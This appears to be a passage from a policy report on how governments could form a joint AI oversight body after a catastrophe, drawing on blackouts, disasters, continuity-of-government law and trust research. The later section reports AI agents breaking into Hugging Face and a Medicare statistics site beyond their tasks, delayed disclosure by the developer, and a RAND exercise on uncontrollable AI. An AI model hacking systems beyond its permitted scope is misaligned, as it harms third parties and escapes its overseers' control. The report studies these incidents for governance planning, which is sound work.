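The Spanish government could still act throughout. It declared an electricity crisis the same day and notified the European Commission, France and Portugal. Its National Security Council ordered an inquiry two days later. Police and fire radio also kept working on batteries and generators, according to a sponsored article in the Catalan newspaper Ara. The claim comes from Cellnex, which runs the equipment and had an interest in making it.

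### When the equipment is damaged

Spain and Portugal could recover within a day because their lines and power stations were largely intact. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, wrecked the equipment. Some places had no electricity for 11 months and others for 18. GAO (2026) describes the 11-month blackout as the longest in US history, but notes that the power authority had neglected its grid for years and owed about $9 billion. A better-maintained grid would probably have recovered sooner.

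At the worst point, 96% of the island's cell sites were out of service. GAO attributes 49% of the outages in September to loss of power, and 79% in October, so lack of electricity became a bigger part of the problem after the storm had passed. Backup lines often had the same weaknesses as the grid. Fibre cables hung from the same poles as the power lines, and the hurricanes damaged more than 20,000 poles in the neighbouring US Virgin Islands.

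Puerto Rico's government could ask Washington for help, but the federal emergency agency, FEMA, was already busy with Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. By the day Hurricane Maria struck, FEMA had deployed all 16 of its incident management teams (FEMA, 2018). Its deployable workforce in Puerto Rico did not peak until 6 December, eleven weeks later, when it reached 1,221 people. The report on a 2011 exercise had warned the agency that the island would need extensive federal help to move supplies.

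The government also took a long time to learn how bad the disaster had been. Its official death count stood at 64 until August 2018, when it adopted an independent estimate of 2,975. A government deciding how to respond to an AI catastrophe could similarly misjudge its severity for months.

Damage to large transformers would delay repairs longest. These transformers change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and local networks, and manufacturers build many of them to order. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that average delivery times for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy found average US waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid, Power Magazine reported. By May 2026, the longest waits for high-capacity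 units had reached four years, according to PwC analysts in pv magazine (2026).

New data centres need transformers, which is part of the reason for the queue. After a catastrophe, a government could shorten its wait by taking units meant for data centres, especially if it had just ordered AI companies to stop expanding. This would work only if the voltages and sizes matched. Delivery would take longer if factories or ports were damaged, or if several countries needed transformers at once, because the factories have few spare units.

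### A severed cable and an evacuated archive

Tonga, a Pacific state of about 100,000 people, lost its only international cable when an undersea volcano erupted on 15 January 2022. The government published its first statement three days later, after Australian and New Zealand aircraft had surveyed the islands. Satellite links restored limited international calling within about a week. A repair ship restored the main cable on 22 February, more than five weeks after the eruption, but the cable to the outer islands did not work again until 2023.

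Tonga signed a contract for backup satellite capacity in 2019, after an earlier cable failure, but because of a dispute with the supplier, Kacific, the service was not running when the volcano erupted. The government could still send naval boats to the outer islands and organise relief, but for a few days it could say very little to the outside world. That would be a serious problem in a crisis where a rival government was waiting to hear that an attack was accidental.

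Ukraine protected its records by moving them abroad. Its law had required government bodies to keep certain data on servers inside the country, but parliament changed the rules on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Within ten weeks the government had moved many of its most important systems to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe, according to Microsoft, which helped with the move. Amazon, which also helped, said it had received more than ten petabytes of data (ten million gigabytes) by that summer. One of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre.

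Copies abroad did not remove every weakness. In December 2024 a cyberattack took down the registers of property, companies and civil records at Ukraine's Justice Ministry, which took about a month to restore them fully. An attacker who can reach a copy through the network can damage it in any country. An offline copy would be safer for chip registers, though officials would have to update it by hand.

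The Ukrainian government was able to negotiate with Russia four days after the invasion began, when their delegates met in Belarus on 28 February 2022. On 16 March Ukraine also joined its electricity grid to continental Europe's, a connection that engineers had spent years preparing and had expected to make in 2023. Institutions on both sides completed this complex technical task during an invasion, but most of the work had been done before it began.

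### Small needs for negotiation, large needs for inspection

Governments can negotiate with very little equipment. A basic satellite phone that sends 2,400 bits a second could transmit a 50,000-word draft treaty (about 300,000 characters) in 17 minutes. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 carried only typed text, with a radio circuit as backup.

Governments also maintain links that don't rely on public networks, including military satellites and shortwave radio, which needs only a transmitter, an aerial and power at each end. Priority calling schemes, which put officials' calls first on ordinary networks, give less protection because they stop working when the network does. Officials also need to have the backup equipment before a disaster. After Hurricane Maria, FEMA did not have enough working satellite phones for Puerto Rico's leaders, according to PBS's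 *FEMA Report Acknowledges Failures in Puerto Rico Disaster Response*.

Inspectors have to travel to data centres, find fuel and lodging there, read the sites' logs and compare them with records held elsewhere. A data centre without power cannot train AI models, so a blackout halts training there, and the other side could check this cheaply with satellite images that show heat. But inspectors cannot test chips or read logs at a site without power. They would learn little about what it had been used for until the power returned, when its owners could also resume training.

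The Spanish inquiry gives some idea of how long technical investigations take even after power has been restored. It relied on companies to provide data voluntarily, and some lacked the equipment or staff to do so. Some measurements had been set up wrongly, and the digital analysis alone took more than 1,200 hours of work. The committee asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish their information, and only one agreed. Ministers presented the report on 17 June, seven weeks after the blackout, according to La Moncloa (2025), the prime minister's office. The committee found no sign of a cyberattack in the organisations it had examined. ENTSO-E's panel published its final report on the causes in March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout.

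Spain restored its electricity in a day but took weeks to rule out an attack. After an AI catastrophe, two governments might restore telephone service and power long before either could show who was responsible. Establishing responsibility would probably take longer if companies had a reason to hide what they knew or if the attackers had deleted the logs.

Enforcement needs the most infrastructure, but armed forces hold their own fuel and communications, so they might keep working when banks and customs services could not. In that case, a joint body could threaten a violator with force before it could threaten economic penalties such as fines, so its members might be reluctant to act on small violations.

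### Compute as something to control and something to use

Computing power is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters and China about 15%. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the shares are rough. Northern Virginia had about 13% of the world's capacity across all kinds of data centre, according to a 2024 study by the Virginia legislature's audit commission.

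Chip production is even more concentrated. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea had the rest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, started making some of them in Arizona in 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

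Losing large data centres would make some of a joint body's work easier, because it would have fewer sites to inspect and large training runs would take longer. A run that takes a month on 100,000 chips would take about ten months on 10,000, giving inspectors more time to find it. Existing models would remain a problem, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

After such losses, governments and companies might also scatter the surviving chips across small sites, to protect them from further damage or to use whatever local power was available. A data centre with 160,000 H100s draws about 200 MW and is easy to spot by satellite. If its chips were divided among 100 buildings, each building would hold 1,600, enough to reach in about a week the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose to ban. Each would draw around 2 MW, no more than an ordinary factory. Inspectors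 would have to find and watch 100 inconspicuous buildings.

Uneven destruction would make it harder for governments to agree to freeze their shares of compute. On Epoch's figures, a catastrophe that destroyed 90% of American compute and none of China's would reduce US compute from 75 units to 7.5, against China's 15. The United States would go from having five times as much compute as China to having half as much. China would have a new reason to keep its advantage, and the United States might refuse to freeze a balance it hoped to reverse. If both countries lost 90%, the ratio would stay the same, and an agreement based on existing shares would be easier to write.

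If Taiwan's chip plants survived, owners could replace the chips they had lost, and a joint body would need to control where new chips went. If the plants were destroyed too, the world's stock of advanced chips would stop growing for years. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three years from the start of construction to mass production, in peacetime and with suppliers intact. A fixed stock is easier to count, but each chip becomes more valuable, so owners have a stronger reason to hide some.

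A joint body also needs compute for its own work. Defenders use it to search network records for intruders and to find and repair software flaws. Inspectors could use it to check declarations by repeating part of a company's training run and comparing the results, which takes few chips. For example, Scher and colleagues would allow a run of 10^23 FLOP with approval and monitoring. Repeating a random 1% of that run takes 10^21 FLOP. At full speed, 16 H100s could do this in about 17 hours, but chips run slower in practice, so a couple of days is more likely.

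Inspectors would need only a small, trusted set of chips, which governments could store in a protected place with its own generator. Defence is more demanding, since defenders may have to protect millions of machines at once. A government that switched off all its data centres to stop dangerous training would lose tools it needed for repairs. It would do better to stop training but keep some sites open for approved work, although it would then be difficult to distinguish that work from training.

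An order to halt data centres could harm the grid if they shut down too suddenly. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia caused data centres to switch about 1,500 MW of demand to their own generators at almost the same moment, and voltage on the grid rose, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Grid operators brought the voltage back under control. After a catastrophe the grid might be too weak to handle such a sudden drop in demand, so officials would have to shut the data centres in stages and warn grid operators first.

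### How decisive the loss of infrastructure is

No government in these four cases stopped functioning. Spain informed its neighbours while its grid was down, and Ukraine negotiated under bombardment. President Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 GW of generating capacity, about half of what the country used at its winter peak. Ministries, courts and banks still kept working. These cases suggest that losing infrastructure slows governments down more often than it stops them.

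But each government had help from somewhere undamaged. Spain began restarting the main sections of its grid with power from France and Morocco. Foreign companies stored Ukraine's data, and neighbouring countries sold it electricity. Tonga depended on a foreign repair ship, and Puerto Rico on a federal government whose mainland offices still worked. A catastrophe that disabled both the United States and China would deprive them of much of that help and leave them competing with everyone else for the same transformers and repair crews.

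Damage on that scale would have to be very widespread. The mainland United States has three main grids with only weak links between them, so a cascade like Spain's would probably stop at the edge of one, but a coordinated attack could strike all three. An attacker could also strike repaired equipment again, as Russia has done in Ukraine, and recovery would then take longer than after a single storm or blackout.

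Even severe damage to power and communications might not prevent talks. Two governments with a few generators, satellite phones and people authorised to speak for them could agree within days to halt AI training. A long blackout would hinder verification much more. Inspectors could probably begin work within weeks if the grid's equipment survived. But if many large transformers were lost, parts of a country could lack reliable power for years, and inspectors would have to compete with hospitals and waterworks for diesel.

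## Officials, legal authority and public trust after severe damage

Two governments can negotiate by satellite phone only if the person at each end has the authority to make commitments for their state. Governments try to preserve that authority through continuity of government, the arrangements that keep lawful decision-making going after a country loses leaders, buildings or communications. Relyea (2003) notes in *Continuity of Government* that some American plans are secret, so outsiders can judge only the public ones.

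### What continuity plans protect

A line of succession sets out in advance who takes over if a leader dies or goes missing. In the United States, the presidential line has 18 people: the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the 15 cabinet secretaries. Alternate sites give officials somewhere to work if they lose their headquarters. Delegations of authority let named officials make particular decisions when they can't reach their superiors. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* covers succession and delegation in executive agencies, and FEMA (2020) also covers essential records and "devolution", in which an agency hands its functions to staff somewhere else.

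Succession arrangements help keep orders lawful. If an unfamiliar official telephones a data centre and tells the operator to stop a training run, the operator needs to know that the order is legal. A rival government also needs to know that the person proposing a joint halt speaks for the state. Confusion about who is in charge arises easily. Hours after a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although he was fourth in line to the presidency. The Continuity of Government Commission, an independent panel that studied succession after 2001, found the presidential system inadequate for an attack that killed or incapacitated several people in the line at once.

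Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign agreements with other states without proving they have the authority. Anyone else normally needs a document called full powers. A government could prepare these documents for several people in different cities at almost no cost.

Continuity plans help less with the later stages of building a joint body. US agencies have traditionally planned to resume essential functions at an alternate site within 12 hours and keep them going for about 30 days. Thirty days is long enough to halt AI training and open talks. But the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates took years to set up and needed far more people than an alternate site can hold.

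The plans also don't guarantee a legislature that can ratify a treaty. In the United States, ratification requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate would probably recover quickly, because most states let their governors appoint replacements. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What if Congress Couldn’t Function in an Emergency?* estimates that at least 80% of seats could be full again within days of an attack that killed all 100 senators. If 80 new senators attended, 54 votes would be enough to ratify a treaty, but the public might question the authority of 54 senators nobody had elected.

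The House has no vote on treaties, but a joint body needs money and domestic laws, and the House has to approve both. The Constitution allows House seats to be filled only by election. If more than 100 are vacant, states must hold special elections within 49 days. Some members doubt the states could meet that deadline, according to Roll Call's *‘Eye-opening, to say the least’* (2024). The House has adopted a rule that lets it work with a reduced quorum in the meantime, but lawyers dispute whether the rule is constitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* explains. Members who are alive but incapacitated pose a separate problem because they still hold their seats. In July 2026, a congressman again proposed a constitutional amendment on replacing members, but Roll Call's *Congress still stalled on continuity 25 years later* (2026) found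 little other movement.

A US president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, as presidents do for most of the country's international commitments. That would suit a temporary halt better than a permanent organisation, because the president cannot fund an organisation without Congress. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The Communist Party publishes no line of succession for its general secretary, who holds the real power, so after a severe attack US officials might not know whom to call.

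### Haiti lost its staff and Costa Rica lost its systems

Haiti shows how much a government can still do when its leaders survive but much of the administration does not. The earthquake of 12 January 2010 brought down the presidential palace, the parliament and nearly all the ministries shortly before 5 p.m., when many officials were still at work. Estimates of the death toll range from under 100,000 to the government's figure of 316,000, with between about a sixth and about a third of civil servants estimated to have died.

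Haiti's president, René Préval, and prime minister, Jean-Max Bellerive, both survived the January 2010 earthquake, so neither had to be replaced. Most ministries were destroyed, and ministers worked from a police compound near the airport. Within days they authorised the US military to run air traffic there. In April, about three months after the earthquake, parliament extended the state of emergency by 18 months and placed some of the state's authority under an Interim Haiti Recovery Commission, which Bellerive chaired jointly with former US President Bill Clinton. Haitians and foreign donors each held about half of the commission's voting seats.

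In May 2011 GAO found that Haiti's recovery commission was still not fully operational, partly because of delays in hiring staff, and its mandate ended that October. Officials had to postpone the February 2010 elections until November, and parliament stopped functioning after the terms of the whole lower house and a third of the Senate ran out in May 2010. Donors sent only about 1% of emergency aid through the government, according to the UN's Office of the Special Envoy for Haiti.

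The commission is an encouraging but limited precedent for reaching an agreement. The foreign members brought the money and most of the expertise. Haiti had little bargaining power to refuse, and it wasn't negotiating with a rival it suspected of cheating.

Cyberattacks disrupted Costa Rica's government computer systems in 2022, but the transfer of power went ahead on schedule. In April, Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group, broke into the Finance Ministry's computers, and the ministry took its tax and customs platforms offline. The attackers targeted nearly 30 public institutions, demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. The government refused to pay. A new president, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. On 31 May another group, Hive, attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals,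 and the agency disconnected its digital medical records.

Staff kept the state running by working on paper, including customs officers processing goods and doctors writing notes. The main tax and customs platforms came back in June, about two months after the first attack. Exporters lost money every day, and many teachers received the wrong pay or none. But the president could still issue orders and had a civil service to carry them out.

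Losing software, as Costa Rica did, seems easier for a joint body to survive, because people who know their work can rebuild a process without it. This works only up to a certain scale. Paper records are adequate for the imports of a country of five million people, but inspectors could hardly use them to reconcile the serial numbers of several million AI chips. A government in Costa Rica's position could therefore agree to a chip count long before it could carry one out.

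### Capacity that governments never had

Haiti's government was already weak before the 2010 earthquake, and charities and foreign agencies provided many public services. Six weeks after it, an earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy struck Chile and killed around 525 people. The epicentre lay offshore, which helped, but Chile also enforced its building codes, and a new president took office on schedule twelve days later. Much of the capacity that Haiti lacked after its earthquake was therefore capacity it had never had.

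The same distinction applies to AI. Let *C(0)* be governments' capacity before any damage. If *C(0)* is already below *C_min*, no level of severity falls within the workable range unless governments gain new capacity after the event. It would then be a mistake to blame the catastrophe or to spend money on bunkers and generators.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) provides evidence that *C(0)* is low for some of the functions a joint body needs. It describes three exercises that RAND ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the state had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released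 an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the officials lost whatever leverage they had gained over the company behind FlowGPT.

The officials in the exercises struggled even though their offices, staff and communications were intact. They had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. Three exercises with perhaps 50 people in total are too small a sample to show how common these problems are, but in a real catastrophe officials would also have to cope with damage to their offices, staff and communications.

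The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found similar gaps in the U.S. government. Its November 2025 report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, warned that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government's plans did not settle who had authority to do what. It recommended making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, the lead agency for AI risks, and preparing contingency plans so that policy could change quickly. It also recommended discussing real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The report came out eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

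The widest comparison is Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), published in November in the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. It covers 24 countries, including the United States and China, using public evidence up to the end of August.

| Function | Countries with fairly stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
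| Responding to incidents and recovering | About 10 |
| Notifying other countries and exercising with them | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Governments are better at writing standards than at intervening, and a halt requires intervention. The comparison leaves out military uses and plans that governments keep secret, so its figures could be too low. They could also be too high, because an arrangement that exists on paper may fail in use.

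China has a strong general system for managing emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, limiting harm and rebuilding. Since February 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 set four levels of severity for incidents at generative AI services and describe what providers should do in each phase. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security breaches, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development are underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities, along with safety measures that companies commit to in advance. Without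 such tests, officials might not recognise an AI emergency.

These gaps are consistent with the Mengesha pilot, whose raters judged that governments could not improvise most of what a loss of control would require. Governments can still build capacity quickly after a shock if the rest of the state is working. Congress established the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, and within a year the agency had hired tens of thousands of airport screeners. It could draw on a functioning Treasury, intact airports and a large labour market. Far fewer people have the skills to inspect AI training than to screen airport passengers.

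### Who can order an AI system shut down

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the United States can take a frontier model offline, although no US law provides for it directly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by late that evening. The company did this because it could not check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

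The order worked quickly because the company had staff on duty and a working network, and wanted to comply. It covered access by foreigners, so a company that could verify nationality might have continued serving Americans. It did not stop anyone from training a new model. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government never published the standard it had applied. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) argues that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if they think disclosure will get the models shut down.

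Other existing powers might be broader. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* names the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. It concludes that full oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. Courts can also overturn a president's actions if they exceed his authority. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A similar delay would leave enough time for a first halt, but not a lasting one.

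Two bills would give federal officials clearer powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November.

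The second bill has a serious gap because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, whereas California gives developers 24 hours when people are in imminent danger, and New York's law will give them 72 hours for safety incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and that no federal plan sets out what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

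In China, regulators led by the Cyberspace Administration can order a provider of generative AI to suspend its service for serious violations. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary limits on network communications in a region to deal with a major security incident. The rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Informal authority probably matters more for such models, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to insist on a legal basis if the party leadership told it to stop.

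Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Act largely exempts research and development before release. A recall removes a model from the European market but does not stop the servers that run it, which for most frontier models are in the United States.

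| Place | Who can act now | What the power covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals to a particular model | Training, and use by Americans |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators, State Council | Public AI services, regional networks | Models used only inside a company |
| European Union | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Servers abroad, most work before release |

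The legal powers are strongest over products that customers already use, but a joint halt would have to begin with training runs inside companies. Maldonado notes that even a well-designed power to switch models off would be fully effective only on models the vendor hosts, not on those the public has downloaded.

### Citizens' trust in their government

A government needs its citizens' trust most when it asks them to make sacrifices. A halt might take away AI services that businesses depend on, and enforcing it might involve sanctions or military action against another country. Legislators who must ratify a treaty also pay attention to whether voters believe the government's account of what happened.

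Trust often rises after an attack. In US national polls, the share of people who trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time rose from about 30% in early 2001 to around 60% in the weeks after 11 September. By the next summer it had fallen to near 40%. The increase was also narrow. In an ABC News poll in January 2002, 68% of respondents trusted the government on national security and terrorism, but only 38% trusted it on domestic matters such as the economy and health care.

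*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2023) combined about 325 studies covering more than 400,000 respondents. On average, terrorism led people to rally behind their leaders, but the effects were modest and varied with the kind of attack and the country. It also made people more hostile to outsiders. Citizens who trust their own government more and are more hostile to outsiders may be less willing to let that government share control with a rival.

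Lockdowns in 2020 had a similar but smaller effect. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) used a survey under way in 15 Western European countries in March and April 2020. It compared people who answered before their country locked down with people who answered afterwards, and found that trust in government was a few per cent higher in the second group. This design measures the first weeks well, but it can't show how long the increase lasted.

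Other evidence suggests that disasters can do lasting damage to trust. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) matched worldwide Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2018 with records of epidemics since 1970. People who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in their government and elections for decades afterwards. The effect was larger where the government had been weak at the time. *Trust Shaken* (Carlin, Love and Zechmeister, 2014) compared earthquakes in Haiti, Chile and El Salvador and also concluded that the state's capability matters, in this case to how damage affects people's trust in one another.

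Cyberattacks may be less likely than bombings to make people rally behind their government. Shandler and Gomez (2022), in *The hidden threat of cyber-attacks*, studied German public opinion around the time of a 2020 ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital and found that exposure to the attack lowered confidence in the government. This is plausibly because people see a hacked hospital as a failure to protect them and have no obvious enemy to unite against. They could see an AI catastrophe the same way, especially if the government had funded the developer, as in RAND's scenario. None of these studies covers a catastrophe that disabled a state, so they are weak evidence about the most severe cases.

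### Trust between governments

Rival governments can sign an agreement with little trust if they can verify it. They need more trust before inspectors arrive, when each side has to believe that the other's halt is real and that its explanation of the event is honest. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Washington said that it had used outdated maps. Beijing did not believe this, and President Jiang Zemin refused to speak to President Clinton by telephone for about a week, although both governments were fully functioning and the line worked. In a RAND exercise on rogue AI agents, participants were also inclined to blame a hostile state.

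Disasters seldom create trust between rivals that had none. Kelman (2012), in *Disaster Diplomacy*, examined many cases and concluded that disasters can speed up diplomacy that is already under way but do not start it. In the best-known example, Greece and Turkey sent each other rescue teams after their earthquakes of August and September 1999, and relations improved greatly, but their foreign ministers had begun talks earlier that summer. This evidence suggests that the American-Chinese incident channel matters partly because the two countries would already be talking when a later crisis came, and the crisis could then speed up their diplomacy.

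### Trust in experts and companies

Inspection and attribution depend on technical experts whom both governments trust. To halt training and secure model weights, governments rely on companies to follow orders and report truthfully, since officials can't yet check much themselves. After a catastrophe, many of the people who understood the systems best would work for the company widely blamed for it.

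Epidemics offer the nearest large-scale evidence. *Revenge of the experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021) used survey answers from about 75,000 people in 138 countries and found that those who had lived through an epidemic as young adults had less trust in individual scientists than others did, but no less trust in science as an undertaking. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, to 73% in October 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. Companies can lose trust faster. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed well-educated, high-earning Japanese people before and after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident and found that the share who trusted energy companies fell from about three-quarters to under a third.

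Experts can also win back trust across a political divide. In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign specialists at the IAEA in Vienna. The delegation's unexpected frankness impressed them, and governments adopted the two nuclear accident conventions a month later. But the delegation had blamed mainly the reactor's operators, and in 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised that account to give much more weight to design flaws.

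## When the AI systems responsible are still running

After an AI catastrophe, governments might have to set up a joint body while the systems that did the damage were still running. Governments can usually start rebuilding once the worst of a disaster is over. By the time Legasov spoke in Vienna, for example, the fire at Chernobyl was long out and Soviet crews were enclosing the wrecked reactor in concrete.

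A system could keep running because nobody has identified it, because nobody can stop it, or because society depends on it too heavily to switch it off. These reasons can overlap, but each would require a different response. Governments would need investigators to find an unidentified system, a way to contain one that is out of control, and substitutes for one that people cannot do without.

### Systems that nobody has identified

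AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The agents entered the systems that run its service on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it apparently did not know whose they were.

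OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and investigators found login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It began containing them that day and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

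Hugging Face stopped the break-in a week before OpenAI understood it. A victim can sometimes end an attack without knowing who is responsible, but only on its own computers. The agents had also attacked another outside service, and Hugging Face could do nothing about that.

OpenAI took much longer to discover an earlier incident in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

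OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. The company waited at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The minister responsible said staff checked that inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

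They found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the website offline. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
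| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The head of government's office knows | No date published | 19 September (92 days) |
| The public knows | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

The Prime Minister's office took 92 days to hear that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days and the government for the other nine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

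Officials had rated the incident as low in impact, which probably explains some of the nine-day delay. They might move faster after a worse incident. But a government has to rate an incident before understanding it, and in this case much of what officials knew came from the company. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

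Australia is an American ally, and Albanese could complain to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person. If the website had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have found the intrusion in July, traced it to an American company and concluded that the US government was behind it. The planned incident channel could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not yet discovered anything to report.

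Both incidents fall far short of a catastrophe. Nobody died, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent in Australia had reached patient records. They also fall short of a loss of control, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and could stop them once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI still took nine days to identify them in one case and up to 54 days in the other, although much of the evidence was on its own computers. A system trying to hide from its developer would presumably take longer to find.

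### Systems that nobody can stop

RAND explored a much worse case in 2025, in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, each with a different group of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and most of the others were RAND analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response.

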